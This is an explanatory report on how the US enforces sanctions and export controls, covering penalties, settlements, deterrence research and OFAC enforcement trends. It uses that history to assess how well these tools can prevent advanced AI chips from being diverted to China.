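# What Sanctions Enforcement History Predicts About Preventing AI Chip Diversion

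## How are breaches of US sanctions and export controls punished?

The United States uses two bodies of law, sanctions and export controls, to keep money, goods and technology from foreign governments, companies and people it regards as threats. Sanctions ban dealings with named countries, companies or people. Export controls require a government licence to send certain goods or technology to certain places, users or uses. They cover the most advanced AI chips, the processors that train and run large AI models, and US rules bar the sale of these chips to China. These chips still reach China through resellers and shell companies, and Chinese firms rent more of them in data centres abroad.

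For about two decades, US agencies have enforced sanctions and export controls mainly by negotiation. A company reports or concedes a breach, pays a penalty and promises to improve its internal controls. That record is the closest thing to a test of how the same methods will work against AI chip diversion.

Three agencies are the main enforcers. The Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), part of the Treasury, administers sanctions and imposes civil penalties for breaking them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, does the same for export controls on chips and other goods with both civilian and military uses. Only the Justice Department can bring criminal charges under either body of law, sometimes after a referral from OFAC or BIS. According to Global Sanctions' *US Enforcement*, the Federal Reserve and New York's Department of Financial Services can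 also penalize banks with weak sanctions controls.

Sanctions restrict dealings with particular parties, so a bank that moves dollars for a blocked company breaks the law even if no goods cross a border. Export controls apply to particular items, and the licence requirement follows an item after it leaves the United States. A reseller in Singapore that sends a controlled server on to China without a licence breaches the controls, as does a distributor inside China that hands one to a forbidden customer. They also cover some goods made abroad. In June 2026 BIS penalised Robert Bosch, the German engineering group, over sensors and software that two of its German subsidiaries had produced. The sales needed a US licence because the plants relied on equipment derived from US technology and the end users were Huawei companies (Miller & Chevalier, *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026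 Mid-Year Update*, 2026).

### Which chips need a licence

BIS sorts chips largely by total processing performance (TPP), a measure of computing power. In October 2022 it began to require licences to send the most powerful data-centre chips, and computers containing them, to China. In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have sorted the world into three tiers, with China in the tier facing near-certain refusal. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. The older licence requirements stayed in place, including those for companies headquartered in China and other countries under a US arms embargo. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), BIS formally removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule only in November 2026, through a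 rule that also added licence requirements for five more countries and for chips in data centres that serve Chinese customers on a large scale.

Meanwhile, the policy on chip exports to China itself had loosened. In January 2026 BIS stopped presuming that it would refuse licences for chips at or below the level of Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X, and began to weigh applications case by case. According to an alert on the legal news site JD Supra, the ceiling is a TPP of 21,000. Sellers must have the chips tested by an independent laboratory in the United States, and the Chinese buyer must screen its own customers.

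The January rule's lenient treatment covers only direct exports from the United States. BIS still presumes refusal when a seller wants to send the same chips to China from a third country, according to Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026). This limit matters for diversion, the movement of a controlled item to a user, place or use that its licence or the law does not allow, because a Malaysian reseller that ships an H200 to Shenzhen without a licence still breaks the law.

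### What the government has to prove

A company can owe a civil penalty for a breach it neither intended nor knew about, a rule lawyers call strict liability. The sanctions regulation, as CustomsMobile reproduces it, allows a civil penalty against anyone who "violates" an order, while the criminal clause applies only to a person who does so "willfully".

Enforcement can be strict, as the case of Applied Materials, a US maker of chip-manufacturing machines, shows. After BIS added one of its customers to the Entity List, a list of foreign parties who may not receive controlled goods without a licence, the company moved some assembly and testing to South Korea. Its compliance staff reasoned that this made the machines foreign goods, but they had applied a test from customs law that does not appear in the export regulations. In February 2026 the company agreed to pay about $252 million, the legal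 maximum. According to Miller & Chevalier, it had moved the work to keep the customer's business, so this was not a purely innocent mistake. BIS's *Guidance on Charging and Penalty Determinations in Settlement of Administrative Enforcement Cases* points towards a warning or no action for a good-faith mistake or simple carelessness.

Some export offences do require "knowledge", which BIS defines to include both certainty about a fact and "an awareness of a high probability" of it. Officials may infer that awareness when a person consciously disregards known facts or deliberately avoids learning the facts. The standard has been part of the export rules since 1996. NYU Compliance & Enforcement traces its wording to the US law on foreign bribery, where it has applied since 1988 to companies that pay bribes through agents. Similarly, asking no questions does not protect a chip seller whose customer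 has no data centre, no history in the industry and an order for thousands of processors.

BIS applied this standard to Cadence Design Systems, which sells chip-design software, alleging that it had "reason to know" that one customer was an alias for China's National University of Defense Technology, which is on the Entity List. In July 2025 Cadence admitted 61 violations and pleaded guilty to a criminal charge, at a combined cost of about $140 million.

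Crimes require wilfulness, which broadly means knowing that the act is unlawful. Knowing who the end user is may not be enough, as the Bosch case suggests. BIS found that Bosch had "knowledge" that Huawei or its affiliates were the end users, but partly attributed the breach to a small compliance team that lacked the expertise to absorb a rule introduced in 2020. The civil penalty was $36 million. The Justice Department declined to prosecute, and Holland & Knight (2026), a law firm, describes the episode as a non-wilful compliance mistake.

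### The legal maximums

In civil cases, the statutory maximum (the largest penalty the law allows) is a fixed sum per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater.

| | Export controls | Sanctions (emergency powers law) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Civil, per violation | $374,474 or twice the transaction's value | $377,700 or twice the transaction's value |
| Criminal fine, per violation | up to $1 million | up to $1 million |
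| Prison, for individuals | up to 20 years | up to 20 years |

The export figures come from BIS's *Penalties* page, and OFAC (2025) set the civil penalty amount for sanctions. Both civil amounts date from January 2025. They normally rise with inflation each year, but a government shutdown meant there was no price index for October 2025. Baker McKenzie's *US Inflation Adjustment for Federal Civil Monetary Penalties Nixed for 2026* (2026) reports that the White House budget office told agencies to keep the old amounts.

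The maximum civil penalty is about $374,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. The fixed sum applies to deals below about $187,000 and can far exceed the value of the sale. For larger deals the maximum is twice the value, so the seller of a $10 million shipment of servers faces at most $20 million in civil penalties. In *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement*, testimony to Congress, Peters (2026), the head of BIS's enforcement arm, called these amounts "not enough to punish and deter bad actors" and pointed out that the law on arms exports allows about $1.2 million per violation.

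### One case from lead to outcome

Exyte, a European company that builds chip factories, settled with BIS in January 2026. Its Chinese subsidiary had supplied controlled items to a plant of SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, which is on the Entity List. Local Chinese distributors delivered the items, so they did not cross a border on the way. Exyte's compliance programme did not properly cover such sales.

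The lead in this case came from the company itself. According to JD Supra's *BIS Imposes $1.5 Million Penalty on Exyte for Unlicensed In-Country Transfers*, Exyte reviewed the transactions internally, investigated, hired outside lawyers and told BIS. This is called voluntary self-disclosure, in which a company reports its own possible violation before the government learns of it, in return for lighter treatment that can include halving the penalty. When companies don't report themselves, leads come from whistleblowers, from customs officers who detain cargo at ports, and from end-use checks, in which officials visit a site to see whether exported goods are in the right place and with the right user.

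Investigators then gather evidence. According to Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem*, a company can expect orders to preserve records, administrative subpoenas (binding demands for documents or testimony), interviews with staff, and sometimes forensic copying of its computers.

BIS can issue a temporary denial order before its investigation ends if it fears that goods are about to move. A denial order bars a company from taking part in trade in US-controlled goods, and other firms break the law if they join it in such a trade. A temporary order takes effect without a hearing, lasts up to 180 days and can be renewed. BIS does not have to show that a particular shipment is leaving on a particular day. Under its procedural rules, *Administrative Enforcement Proceedings*, past conduct that was deliberate and covert can be enough to justify an order. BIS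 can also extend an order to related companies to stop the target from trading through an affiliate.

Once it has established the facts, the Office of Export Enforcement, the BIS unit that runs investigations, chooses a response. It may close the file or send a warning letter, which describes the apparent violation and urges compliance but carries no penalty and makes no final finding. For somewhat worse conduct, it can impose a denial order instead of a fine and suspend the order as long as the company trains its staff and meets other conditions. For more serious conduct, it can issue a charging letter, the formal complaint that opens a civil case.

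BIS sent Exyte a proposed charging letter, a draft that it shows a company before filing anything. Exyte admitted the conduct and agreed to pay $1.5 million in a settlement, an agreement that ends an enforcement case without a trial, usually in exchange for a payment and promises about compliance. The Assistant Secretary for Export Enforcement approved the settlement, and no judge took part.

Companies do not always have to pay the penalty. In April 2026 BIS settled with a Californian manufacturer that had sold about $400,000 worth of polyvinyl alcohol brushes, through distributors, to two Chinese companies on the Entity List. KPMG's *U.S. BIS reaches settlement with manufacturer for export control violations* (2026) reports 18 violations. The fixed sum per violation would alone allow a penalty of about $6.7 million, but BIS set it at $1.7 million and suspended it. A company with a suspended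 penalty normally pays only if it breaks the terms of its probation.

BIS may also require training, or audits by the company's own staff or a qualified outsider. Some settlements and guilty pleas go further and require a monitor, an outside person or firm that checks the company's compliance and reports to the government.

Criminal cases diverge from this process early. In August 2025 the Justice Department charged two Chinese nationals with exporting AI chips through a Californian company, ALX Solutions. Prosecutors allege that the pair routed shipments through freight forwarders in Singapore and Malaysia to hide their destination, and the company had failed a BIS end-use check in Singapore. A case like this begins with a complaint or indictment, without settlement talks first. After a conviction, BIS can deny export privileges for up to ten years.

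BIS can also add a foreign party to the Entity List by amending its regulations, without a charge, a hearing or a fine. The burden then falls on everyone who might supply that party. BIS can therefore use listing against foreign intermediaries (the resellers, brokers, server makers, freight firms and shell companies between a chip maker and the final user), including some that would never answer a charging letter. BIS added 143 entries in 2025 and none in the first half of 2026.

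OFAC follows a similar procedure but uses different names. Its mildest written response is a cautionary letter. A finding of violation records a breach without a fine. In a pre-penalty notice, OFAC tells a company what it intends to charge.

### Why companies settle

Most sanctions cases with a public civil penalty end in settlement, and BIS calls the settlement process "integral to the enforcement program". The procedural rules give companies good reasons to settle. A company has 30 days to answer a charging letter or it loses by default. If it contests the charges, it faces document requests, depositions and a hearing before an administrative law judge, where the ordinary rules of evidence do not apply. The judge only recommends a decision to the Under Secretary who heads BIS, who can change it even if the company won. The company can go to federal court only after that.

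Refusing to settle can also lead to a larger penalty. When a case settles early, BIS generally charges only the most serious violation in each transaction. If talks fail, it reserves the right to charge every violation and to seek a larger penalty than its guidelines would suggest. Charging letters are public while a case is still running, so customers and investors can see the charges against a company that contests them. Many exporters also depend on licences from BIS, which it can suspend or revoke over an apparent violation.

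A civil settlement does not bind the Justice Department, but it can help a violator avoid prosecution. In the Bosch case, prosecutors cited the BIS penalty as one reason for declining to prosecute. The export-control statute also lets BIS consider a violator's record of cooperation when it sets a civil penalty.

The agencies need settlements as much as companies do. Export Enforcement had $87 million in fiscal 2025, and litigating every case on that budget would have left few agents to look for new ones. Peters told Congress that the office's resources were "spread thin" and that violators exploit its limited numbers. Congress has since added $44 million a year for enforcement, and BIS has asked for a further $215 million for 2027, which would more than double the enforcement team.

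Settlements make these cases harder to learn from because no judge has tested the evidence. When a company settles before formal charges, the official record consists of the proposed charging letter, the agreement and the order, and nobody can appeal or reopen the case. Exyte and Cadence admitted what BIS described, so their conduct is established about as firmly as a settlement can establish it. When a company pays to resolve allegations without admitting them, the government's account remains an allegation, even if the penalty is large.

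## When does the threat of a fine deter?

Penalizing a past breach prevents future ones mainly by changing what sellers expect. *Crime and Punishment* (Becker 1974, first published in 1968) gave economists their standard account of deterrence. In this account, people commit an offence if they expect to gain more from it than from using the same time and money elsewhere. Offenders can have the same motives as other people but face different benefits and costs.

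### The deterrence condition

Suppose an evader buys a shipment of servers worth V and resells it in China at a profit of m × V, where m is the margin. The chance of being caught is p. An evader who is caught gives up the profit and pays a penalty of F × V. The expected gain from the shipment is therefore

(1 − p) × mV − p × FV

Evasion does not pay when this is less than zero. V cancels out, which leaves m < p × (m + F), or

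p > m / (m + F)

The size of the shipment makes no difference. What counts is how large the penalty is compared with the margin.

The table shows the threshold in three cases, all with a margin of 0.5, or 50 cents of profit on each dollar of hardware. The inputs are assumptions, not estimates of what smugglers earn or how often officials catch them.

| Case | F | Chance of being caught needed to deter |
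| --- | --- | --- |
| Immediate fine of twice the shipment's value | 2 | 20% |
| Same fine five years later, discounted at 10% a year | 1.24 | 29% |
| Shell company with assets worth 5% of the shipment | 0.05 | 91% |

The first case assumes that the government imposes the largest fine the law allows on a large deal. Applied Materials paid the maximum, but a company that expects to settle for half the value of its shipment is deterred only if its chance of being caught is at least 50%. On a $50,000 shipment, the maximum is instead a fixed sum per violation, about 7.5 times the shipment's value, so a 6% chance of being caught is enough to deter.

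The second case allows for delay. At a discount rate of 10% a year, a dollar due in five years is worth about 62 cents today. Delay is normal in chip cases. The exports alleged in the ALX Solutions prosecution began in October 2022, almost three years before the charges. *5G CATS* (2026), a proposal for tracking chips over mobile networks, notes that investigators reconstructed this and similar cases from shipping and payment records months or years later.

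In the third case the law cannot take more than the company has. Raising the legal maximum tenfold would leave the threshold at 91%.

The threshold depends on whether a caught offender keeps the profit. In Becker's version the offender keeps it and pays the fine, so the threshold is m / F, or 25% instead of 20%. *ECO/CPO-DAG* (2026), a technical proposal for exposing false records in supply chains, starts from the expected-gain formula above and assumes a single deal and a party that is indifferent to risk. Deterrence is stronger if the party dislikes risk or expects to trade again, and weaker if partners lower p by covering for one another.

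### Can a larger fine make up for a small chance of being caught?

In theory, a fine can deter even if few offenders are caught. An offender who is indifferent to risk cares only about the expected fine, which is the chance of punishment multiplied by the size of the fine. Catching people costs money, while a fine only transfers it, so Becker concluded that the cheapest way to deter such offenders is to catch very few and fine them enormously.

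OFAC moved toward fewer, larger penalties in the 2000s and 2010s. According to *Deterrence and Disclosure* (2019), a commentary from the Washington think tank CNAS, it took 153 enforcement actions against companies in 2003, with an average penalty of about $23,000, and seven in 2018, with an average of about $8.2 million. The commentary calls this approach "whale-hunting", in which a few prominent cases are meant to frighten deliberate violators and persuade other firms to invest in compliance.

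The law caps the fine for diverting chips at twice the value of the shipment, which limits how far larger fines can make up for a low chance of being caught. If the smuggler's profit is half the value of the shipment, a fine would have to be 9.5 times the shipment's value to deter at a 5% chance of being caught, and almost 50 times at a 1% chance.

The evidence on individual offenders also favours catching more of them. The criminologist Nagin writes in *Deterrence* that the certainty of being caught deters more than the severity of the punishment. A careful study in Florida found almost no drop in offending at 18, the age at which much harsher adult penalties begin. But being caught must still lead to some unpleasant consequence. In a randomised trial on unpaid court fines, the imminent threat of even a short jail stay was a powerful incentive to pay.

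Dušek and Traxler (2020), in *Learning from Law Enforcement*, studied speeding tickets, which resemble civil penalties. Using speed-camera records covering more than a million cars, they found that a ticket cut reoffending by 70% and that a higher fine had little additional effect.

Becker explained this pattern by people's attitudes to risk. A 10% rise in the chance of punishment and a 10% rise in the fine increase the expected fine equally, so people who respond more to the chance must like risk. Nagin offers another explanation, that being caught does harm in itself because it brings censure and loss of standing whatever the sentence. Nagin's explanation suits a listed company, whose customers and banks will read about the case, but not a shell company that nobody has heard of.

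Researchers disagree more about the speed of punishment. A review published by the consultancy NSI (2024) ranks speed second, behind certainty and ahead of severity. Nagin finds its effect ambiguous in theory, since a person may reasonably prefer to serve a prison term sooner. But he accepts that people are always better off paying a fine later, and fines are the main penalty companies face.

The evidence is weaker for companies. *Corporate Crime Deterrence* (Simpson, Rorie and colleagues, 2014) systematically reviewed research on laws, inspections and punishments aimed at corporate offending. Of the 25 average effects it calculated, 16 pointed towards deterrence, but only four were statistically significant and none was large. Punitive sanctions alone had no consistent effect on companies or individuals. Studies without statistical controls tended to find more deterrence, which suggests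 that some of the apparent effect comes from other differences between firms.

Combinations of measures, such as inspections together with penalties, did better, with a small but significant average effect across six company-level studies. All six compared firms at one point in time, so they cannot show that the treatment came before the improvement. *What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016), a later article on the same research, connected this result with responsive regulation, the idea that regulators should begin with persuasion and escalate to punishment when it fails.

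These results do not show that fines are useless. Most of the averages rest on fewer than ten studies. van Rooij and Fine, in *How to Punish a Corporation*, also suggest that punishment may work only above some minimum level of certainty. If so, studies of rarely enforced rules would find no effect, even if the same fines would deter at a higher rate of detection. Under the deterrence condition, too, raising p from 2% to 10% does not deter a seller whose threshold is 20%.

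### What the formula leaves out

Deterrence depends on the seller's own estimate of p. Van Rooij and Fine report that corporate offenders often do not know how the law is enforced and do not recognise major cases. The sales manager of a small server reseller may never hear of a penalty that lawyers discuss widely. F can also be smaller than the fine an agency announces, because US agencies collect well under half of the fines they impose, according to van Rooij and Fine. If the government collects only half, F falls from 2 to 1 and the threshold for p rises from 20% to 33%.

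The formula also treats the company as one person, but in a large firm managers make the decisions and shareholders pay the fines. *Profitable Misconduct, Corporate Governance, and Law Enforcement* (Admati, Atkinson and Pfleiderer, 2025) models a company whose owners set a manager's pay to maximise profit, knowing that some misconduct is profitable even after fines. In its numerical example, a fine proportional to the misconduct reduces it by more than a quarter if the manager's pay stays the same. But the fine also makes the manager's work less rewarding, so the owners raise the manager's share of profits from 0.40% to 0.42%, which undoes about 40% of the reduction. The numbers are illustrative, but they show how a company can offset part of a fine's effect by changing its managers' incentives.

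Fining the manager personally does not solve this, because the company can promise to cover the fine or buy insurance against it. *When “Good” Corporate Governance Creates Incentives for Bad Behavior* (Harrison, 2025) gives the example of Pacific Gas & Electric, the California utility whose power lines started a wildfire that killed 85 people in 2018. Its executives and board members settled a civil suit for $117 million, and insurers paid all of it.

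Prison is harder to pass on to others than a fine. Becker valued a prison term in money, as lost earnings plus whatever the person would pay to stay free. Suppose the organiser of a $1 million shipment works through the shell company in the table and would pay $5 million to avoid prison. If being caught always leads to prison, the chance of being caught needed to deter the organiser falls from 91% to about 9%. In practice, a prosecutor has to prove wilfulness and have the defendant in custody. Admati and colleagues suggest that criminal liability for leaders may be the most powerful deterrent to serious corporate misconduct, but note that governments have often been reluctant to prosecute executives.

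For companies that depend on US technology, losing a licence can cost more than any fine. If a denial order would cost a seller future profits worth three times the shipment's value, a 9% chance of punishment would be enough to deter the sale, compared with 20% for the fine alone. A large chip or server company would lose far more than three times the value of any single deal, so even a remote chance of a denial order should deter it.

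The threat of a fine deters a company only if the company believes the government would carry it out. Admati and colleagues point out that officials hold back from severe sanctions on large companies for fear of hurting employees, customers and suppliers. A denial order against a major server maker would also disrupt American data centres. *Sanctioning corporate crime* reports that the 50 US companies with the highest revenue each had about 12 violations a year between 2016 and 2020, and that all of them reoffended. But firms of that size are subject to thousands of rules, and the figures do not show how many violations the fines prevented.

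### Careless firms, incurious sellers and professional evaders

Companies differ in how often they offend and why. *Understanding Corporate Criminal Careers* (Kluin, Schell-Busey and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 33 studies that followed companies over time. Many companies offended occasionally, some chronically and others never. It also argues that the remedy should fit the cause, so a firm that breaks one kind of rule because it lacks expertise needs enforcement aimed at that gap. In chip diversion, it helps to distinguish careless firms that want to comply, sellers that profit from not asking questions, and professional evaders.

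For a careless firm, the fine affects how much to spend on compliance. Such a firm does not weigh the profit from a breach against the fine, because it does not know it is breaking the rules. Bosch, which had a small compliance team and had failed to absorb a rule, is close to this type. Suppose a distributor sells $50 million of controlled hardware a year and, without screening, 2% of it would go to forbidden users. That is $1 million of unlawful sales and a maximum fine of $2 million. With a 20% chance of being caught, perfect screening saves $400,000 a year in expected fines. With a 2% chance, it saves $40,000, which would not pay for a compliance officer.

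Guidance and training are inexpensive ways to reach a firm that will act on what it learns. Warning letters, required audits and leniency for self-disclosure also suit such a firm. The speed-camera result suggests that a modest penalty will often be enough if the firm expects to be caught. A very large fine adds little if nobody on the staff understands the rule.

The incurious seller is a genuine business that could find out where its products are going but prefers not to. It has assets, licences and a reputation, so a fine can hurt it, but doubt about what it knew protects it. Where an offence requires knowledge, p is the chance that investigators trace the chips multiplied by the chance that they can then prove the seller's awareness. If they trace 40% of diverted shipments but can prove awareness in only a quarter of those cases, p is 10%, half the 20% needed for deterrence in the table's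 first case.

BIS's definition of knowledge includes deliberately avoiding the facts, which makes it one of the most useful tools against a seller that chooses not to look into its customers. Duties to check customers and keep records also help, because a seller that has to write down what it found can no longer plausibly claim that it never looked. Once the government can prove that the seller knew, large fines, the threat to its licences and the prosecution of individual managers all help deter it. Guidance does little, since the seller's problem is not a lack of information.

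Professional evaders set up companies to break the rules and abandon those companies when officials get close. Fines barely affect these evaders, as the 91% threshold shows, and neither does damage to a company's reputation. An Entity List entry or denial order can stop trade with a named company, but the evader can resume trading by registering another. Compliance monitors have no continuing business to supervise.

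If officials seize the shipment, the evader loses the purchase price as well as the profit. With the same 50% margin and a shell company that has almost no assets, the threshold falls from 91% to about 32%. This works only if the evader's own money is tied up in the hardware, since a customer who has paid in advance bears the loss instead. Officials must also seize the chips in transit, which they cannot do if they discover the diversion in payment records two years later.

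Prison can deter organisers who live in the United States or travel to countries that would extradite them. It is a much weaker threat to someone who runs the business from China. When both the organiser and the chips are out of reach, the government's remaining leverage is over the solvent company that sold the hardware to the shell company.

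## Have penalties changed how companies trade?

The companies that sell to intermediaries often have assets and reputations to lose, so the threat of a penalty should change what they sell and to whom. Researchers can look for this effect by comparing OFAC's penalties with the trade that followed, because the office has published its penalties since 2003 and changed its methods sharply a few years later. This research concerns sanctions, but the maximum civil fines for sanctions violations follow almost the same formula as those for export control violations.

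### From many small fines to a few very large ones

In the mid-2000s a sanctions fine was a minor business expense. Political scientists Early and Preble calculated that OFAC fined US firms an average of $31,658 between 2003 and 2008. In 2007 Congress raised the maximum to $250,000 per violation or twice the value of the transaction. Because each unlawful transaction counts as a separate violation, a bank that had handled thousands of payments for a sanctioned country could now owe hundreds of millions of dollars.

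| | 2003–2008 | 2009–2016 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Enforcement actions per year | 90 | 20 |
| Average fine, US firms | $31,658 | $2.3 million |
| Average fine, foreign firms | $2.6 million | $139 million |
| Share of actions against foreign firms | 4% | 20% |

In 2017 and 2018 the average fine on US firms fell to about $935,000, while the share of actions against foreign firms rose to 43%.

Early and Preble (2020), in *Going Fishing versus Hunting Whales*, describe OFAC's shift from "fishing" to whale hunting. Their evidence is counts and averages, and Portela (2021), in *Article Review 147*, notes that the article contains no regression. The article therefore shows what OFAC did but not how companies responded. OFAC also shifted its targets in these years from small firms dealing with Cuba to banks handling business with Iran, so any before-and-after comparison mixes the effect of larger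 fines with the effect of pursuing different companies.

The penalties behind these averages also vary widely. According to OFAC's *2018 Civil Penalties and Enforcement Information*, the French bank Société Générale paid $54 million that year and Cobham Holdings paid $87,507. In 2014 the French bank BNP Paribas settled for more than $963 million, while Branch Banking & Trust, an American bank, paid $19,125. Bloomberg Law's *Recent Developments and Trends in Economic Sanctions and Export Controls Enforcement* reports that ten settlements with financial institutions made up 90% of OFAC's settlement total from 2009 to 2016.

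One or two cases largely determine OFAC's penalty total for a year. Its settlements totaled about $21.6 million in 2016, the lowest since 2008, and its penalties reached about $1.5 billion in 2023. McCart and Maloney (2024), in *U.S. Sanctions Review*, count eight actions worth $984.9 million in the second half of 2023, of which the cryptocurrency exchange Binance accounted for $968.6 million. The total fell to $48.8 million in 2024.

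In 2025 OFAC imposed more than $265 million in penalties in 14 actions. Sidley's *Five Key Takeaways From 2025 U.S. Sanctions Enforcement* attributes about 81% of the total to one case, against GVA Capital, a San Francisco venture capital firm. OFAC (2025) determined that GVA had knowingly managed an investment for a sanctioned Russian oligarch and had failed to comply with a subpoena. GVA did not settle, and OFAC imposed the statutory maximum of about $216 million. The yearly totals count the penalties OFAC imposes, which can be more than it collects.

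Holland & Knight's *US Economic Sanctions* (2026) counts five OFAC actions by mid-August 2026. OFAC announced at least three more in September and October, for amounts between $175,015 and $11.7 million. In February, an individual settled for $3,777,000 for managing Syrian real estate companies. Hughes Hubbard's *Sanctions in a Snap* (2026) describes this as the largest civil penalty against an individual.

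### Why rare but large fines might work

With 14 public actions in a year, the chance that OFAC will publicly penalise any particular firm is tiny. Research on individual offenders suggests that this should weaken deterrence. Supporters of whale-hunting reply that managers, like other people, judge a risk by the examples that come to mind instead of calculating the odds, and pay little attention to how unlikely an outcome is when it frightens them. A compliance officer who remembers BNP Paribas may therefore act as if the next large fine could easily fall on their own bank.

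If this is right, OFAC should get more deterrence from fining well-known companies. A statistical analysis of the 207 firms that OFAC penalised between 2010 and 2021 found a pattern consistent with that strategy. It scored each firm's prominence by whether it was publicly traded, was in the Fortune 500 and had a well-known brand. Among US firms, the average penalty was about five times as large for the most prominent as for the least. Among foreign firms the ratio was more than 18, but this estimate is much less certain because the sample included only 53 foreign firms.

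The analysis adjusted for how serious OFAC considered the violations, whether the firm had disclosed them, its industry and the administration in office. But it did not adjust for the value of the transactions, which helps set the maximum legal penalty. Large companies tend to do large deals, so transaction value, rather than fame, may explain some of the gap. The sample also contains only firms that OFAC chose to penalise.

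Publicity differs greatly between companies. In July 2017 OFAC announced a $2 million penalty against Exxon, which the company contested in court, and a $12 million settlement with CSE Global, a Singaporean engineering company. Exxon's case drew 730 press mentions in the month before and the month after, far more than CSE's. The count covers mainly English-language news, but it suggests that a penalty on a Singaporean server reseller would frighten fewer people than a smaller one on a well-known American company.

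Investors also seem to react to penalties. Companies that OFAC had penalised for sanctions or money-laundering violations had lower stock valuations in the following quarter than companies it had not penalised. The penalties may have caused the difference, or the penalised companies may have had other problems that investors disliked. A private reseller has no share price to protect, but its bank may still close its accounts.

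### Trade after a penalty

The most direct test is *Does Punishing Sanctions Busters Work?* (Early and Peterson, 2022), which examined how OFAC penalties from 2003 to 2015 affected US trade with sanctioned countries. Early and Peterson knew of no earlier statistical work on how specific enforcement policies affect companies. They expected trade to be lower after a penalty, especially when penalties were more frequent or more severe. They also expected penalties on foreign violators to discourage US firms. They found that enforcement reduced this trade.

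The finding is evidence that companies respond to enforcement as well as to the law on paper. It does not settle whether fishing or whale-hunting works better, because in theory both the frequency and the severity of penalties matter. The effect of the fines is also hard to isolate, because the United States, the European Union and the UN tightened their sanctions on Iran in the same years that OFAC imposed its first very large fines on banks. Trade with Iran would have fallen even if OFAC had fined nobody. An analysis can adjust for the sanctions in force, but it is hard to measure how seriously companies took them.

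Early and Peterson (2024), in *The Enforcement of U.S. Economic Sanctions and Global De-risking Behavior*, then studied trade between sanctioned countries and the rest of the world over the same years. More frequent and more severe US penalties were associated with significant falls in this trade, even when the penalised company came from neither of the two trading countries. A fine on a French bank, for example, might be followed by a drop in trade between Japan and Iran. Early and Peterson interpret this as companies cutting ties with a whole country to avoid any risk of a US penalty.

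The result suggests that US enforcement can influence companies that Washington does not directly regulate, which matters for chips because diversion usually runs through third countries. Peterson's *Sanctions and Third-party Compliance with US Foreign Policy Preferences* reports a related pattern for dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military purposes. After the Cold War, third countries exported fewer of these goods to states under relevant US sanctions. The study measures the effect of sanctions rather than penalties, so it cannot show how much enforcement contributed. Both results are also country-level correlations, and a few determined smugglers could prosper while total trade declines.

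### What a fall in recorded trade can mean

Customs data record the value of goods moving between two countries, but not whether each sale was lawful or who finally used the product. Several kinds of behaviour can therefore produce the same fall in US exports to a sanctioned country.

| What companies do after a penalty | Recorded US exports to the target | Recorded third-country exports to the target | Banned goods reaching the target |
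| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stop banned sales | Fall | No change | Fall |
| Stop banned and lawful sales | Fall further | May also fall | Fall |
| Reroute goods through a third country and declare them | Fall | Rise | Little change |
| Reroute goods and hide the destination | Fall | No change | Little change |

Suppose US exports to a sanctioned country drop from $100 million to $60 million after a large fine. Only $15 million of that drop might be banned sales that stopped. Another $15 million might be lawful sales that nervous companies gave up, and the remaining $10 million might be goods that now travel through a third country. Export totals alone can't distinguish this split from others that add up to $40 million.

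Third-country data help rule out one of these explanations. If companies had openly rerouted large volumes, trade between third countries and the targets should have risen after US penalties, but Early and Peterson found that it fell. Their data would not show a shipment that a trader declared as staying in Dubai and then sent on to Iran without papers. Researchers can look for such cases by comparing one country's export records with the other's import records, but the comparison fails if the trader lies to both customs offices or the target does not publish its data. Goods for Russia moved through third countries on a large scale after 2022, well after the study period ended.

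Over-compliance, where companies avoid lawful business for fear of breaking the rules, is easier to recognise in individual cases than in trade totals. Portela describes humanitarian organisations complaining that banks refused to handle payments for relief work after the United States reimposed sanctions on Iran. Sanctions programmes normally exempt such work. But a bank loses only a small fee by refusing a relief payment, and could lose millions if it accepts one that turns out to be unlawful.

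Over-compliance is a harmful side effect of sanctions meant to spare civilians, but its effects are more mixed for chips. A server maker that refused every new customer in Malaysia would lose lawful sales and push some buyers towards Chinese suppliers, but it would also turn away shell companies it could not have identified. Fear of fines is therefore useful even when a chip seller knows little about its customers. However, the seller has to care more about the possible fine than the lost sale, and a multimillion-dollar server order is much harder to refuse than a small payment fee.

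### Where German banks moved their business

Bank records show rerouting more clearly than customs data because regulators can see a company's home office and its foreign affiliates separately. Efing, Goldbach and Nitsch (2018), in *Freeze! Financial Sanctions and Bank Responses*, studied eleven cases in which the EU or the UN froze the assets of people or organisations in a country. They used confidential monthly reports to Germany's central bank from 2002 to 2015, which list the assets of about 2,000 banks by country, including those of German banks' branches and subsidiaries abroad.

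One study compared how banks' assets changed in countries placed under sanctions with how they changed in countries without sanctions. Banks in Germany cut their assets in the sanctioned countries by 38%. The foreign affiliates of German banks did not significantly change theirs on average, but affiliates outside the member countries of the Financial Action Task Force, an international body that sets standards against money laundering, increased theirs by 66%.

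A war or economic crisis in the sanctioned country could reduce demand for loans and explain part of the 38% fall. Efing and colleagues therefore compared banks in different places that were lending to the same country in the same month. A drop in demand should affect a bank in Frankfurt and its affiliate in Malta alike. The gap between domestic and foreign lenders remained, so the lender's location mattered.

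The increase at the less regulated affiliates was large in percentage terms but small in money, because they held only 2.6% of all foreign affiliates' assets in sanctioned countries at the end of 2015. Suppose German banks hold €100 million of assets in a sanctioned country through their domestic offices and €50 million through foreign affiliates, of which 2.6%, or €1.3 million, is in affiliates outside the task force's member countries. If the average changes applied to every euro, domestic assets would fall by €38 million and the less regulated affiliates would add about €0.9 million. Rerouting inside these banks would offset about 2% of the domestic cut. The data do not cover lending by unrelated banks, which might have replaced the German lending entirely.

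The study also does not show that the affiliates broke the law. The records do not identify borrowers, and a freeze usually covers only a few people and organisations in a country. Efing and colleagues suggest that German groups may have moved lawful business to places with less paperwork. If so, the domestic fall partly reflects lawful business that moved abroad, and neither the fall nor the rise measures evasion.

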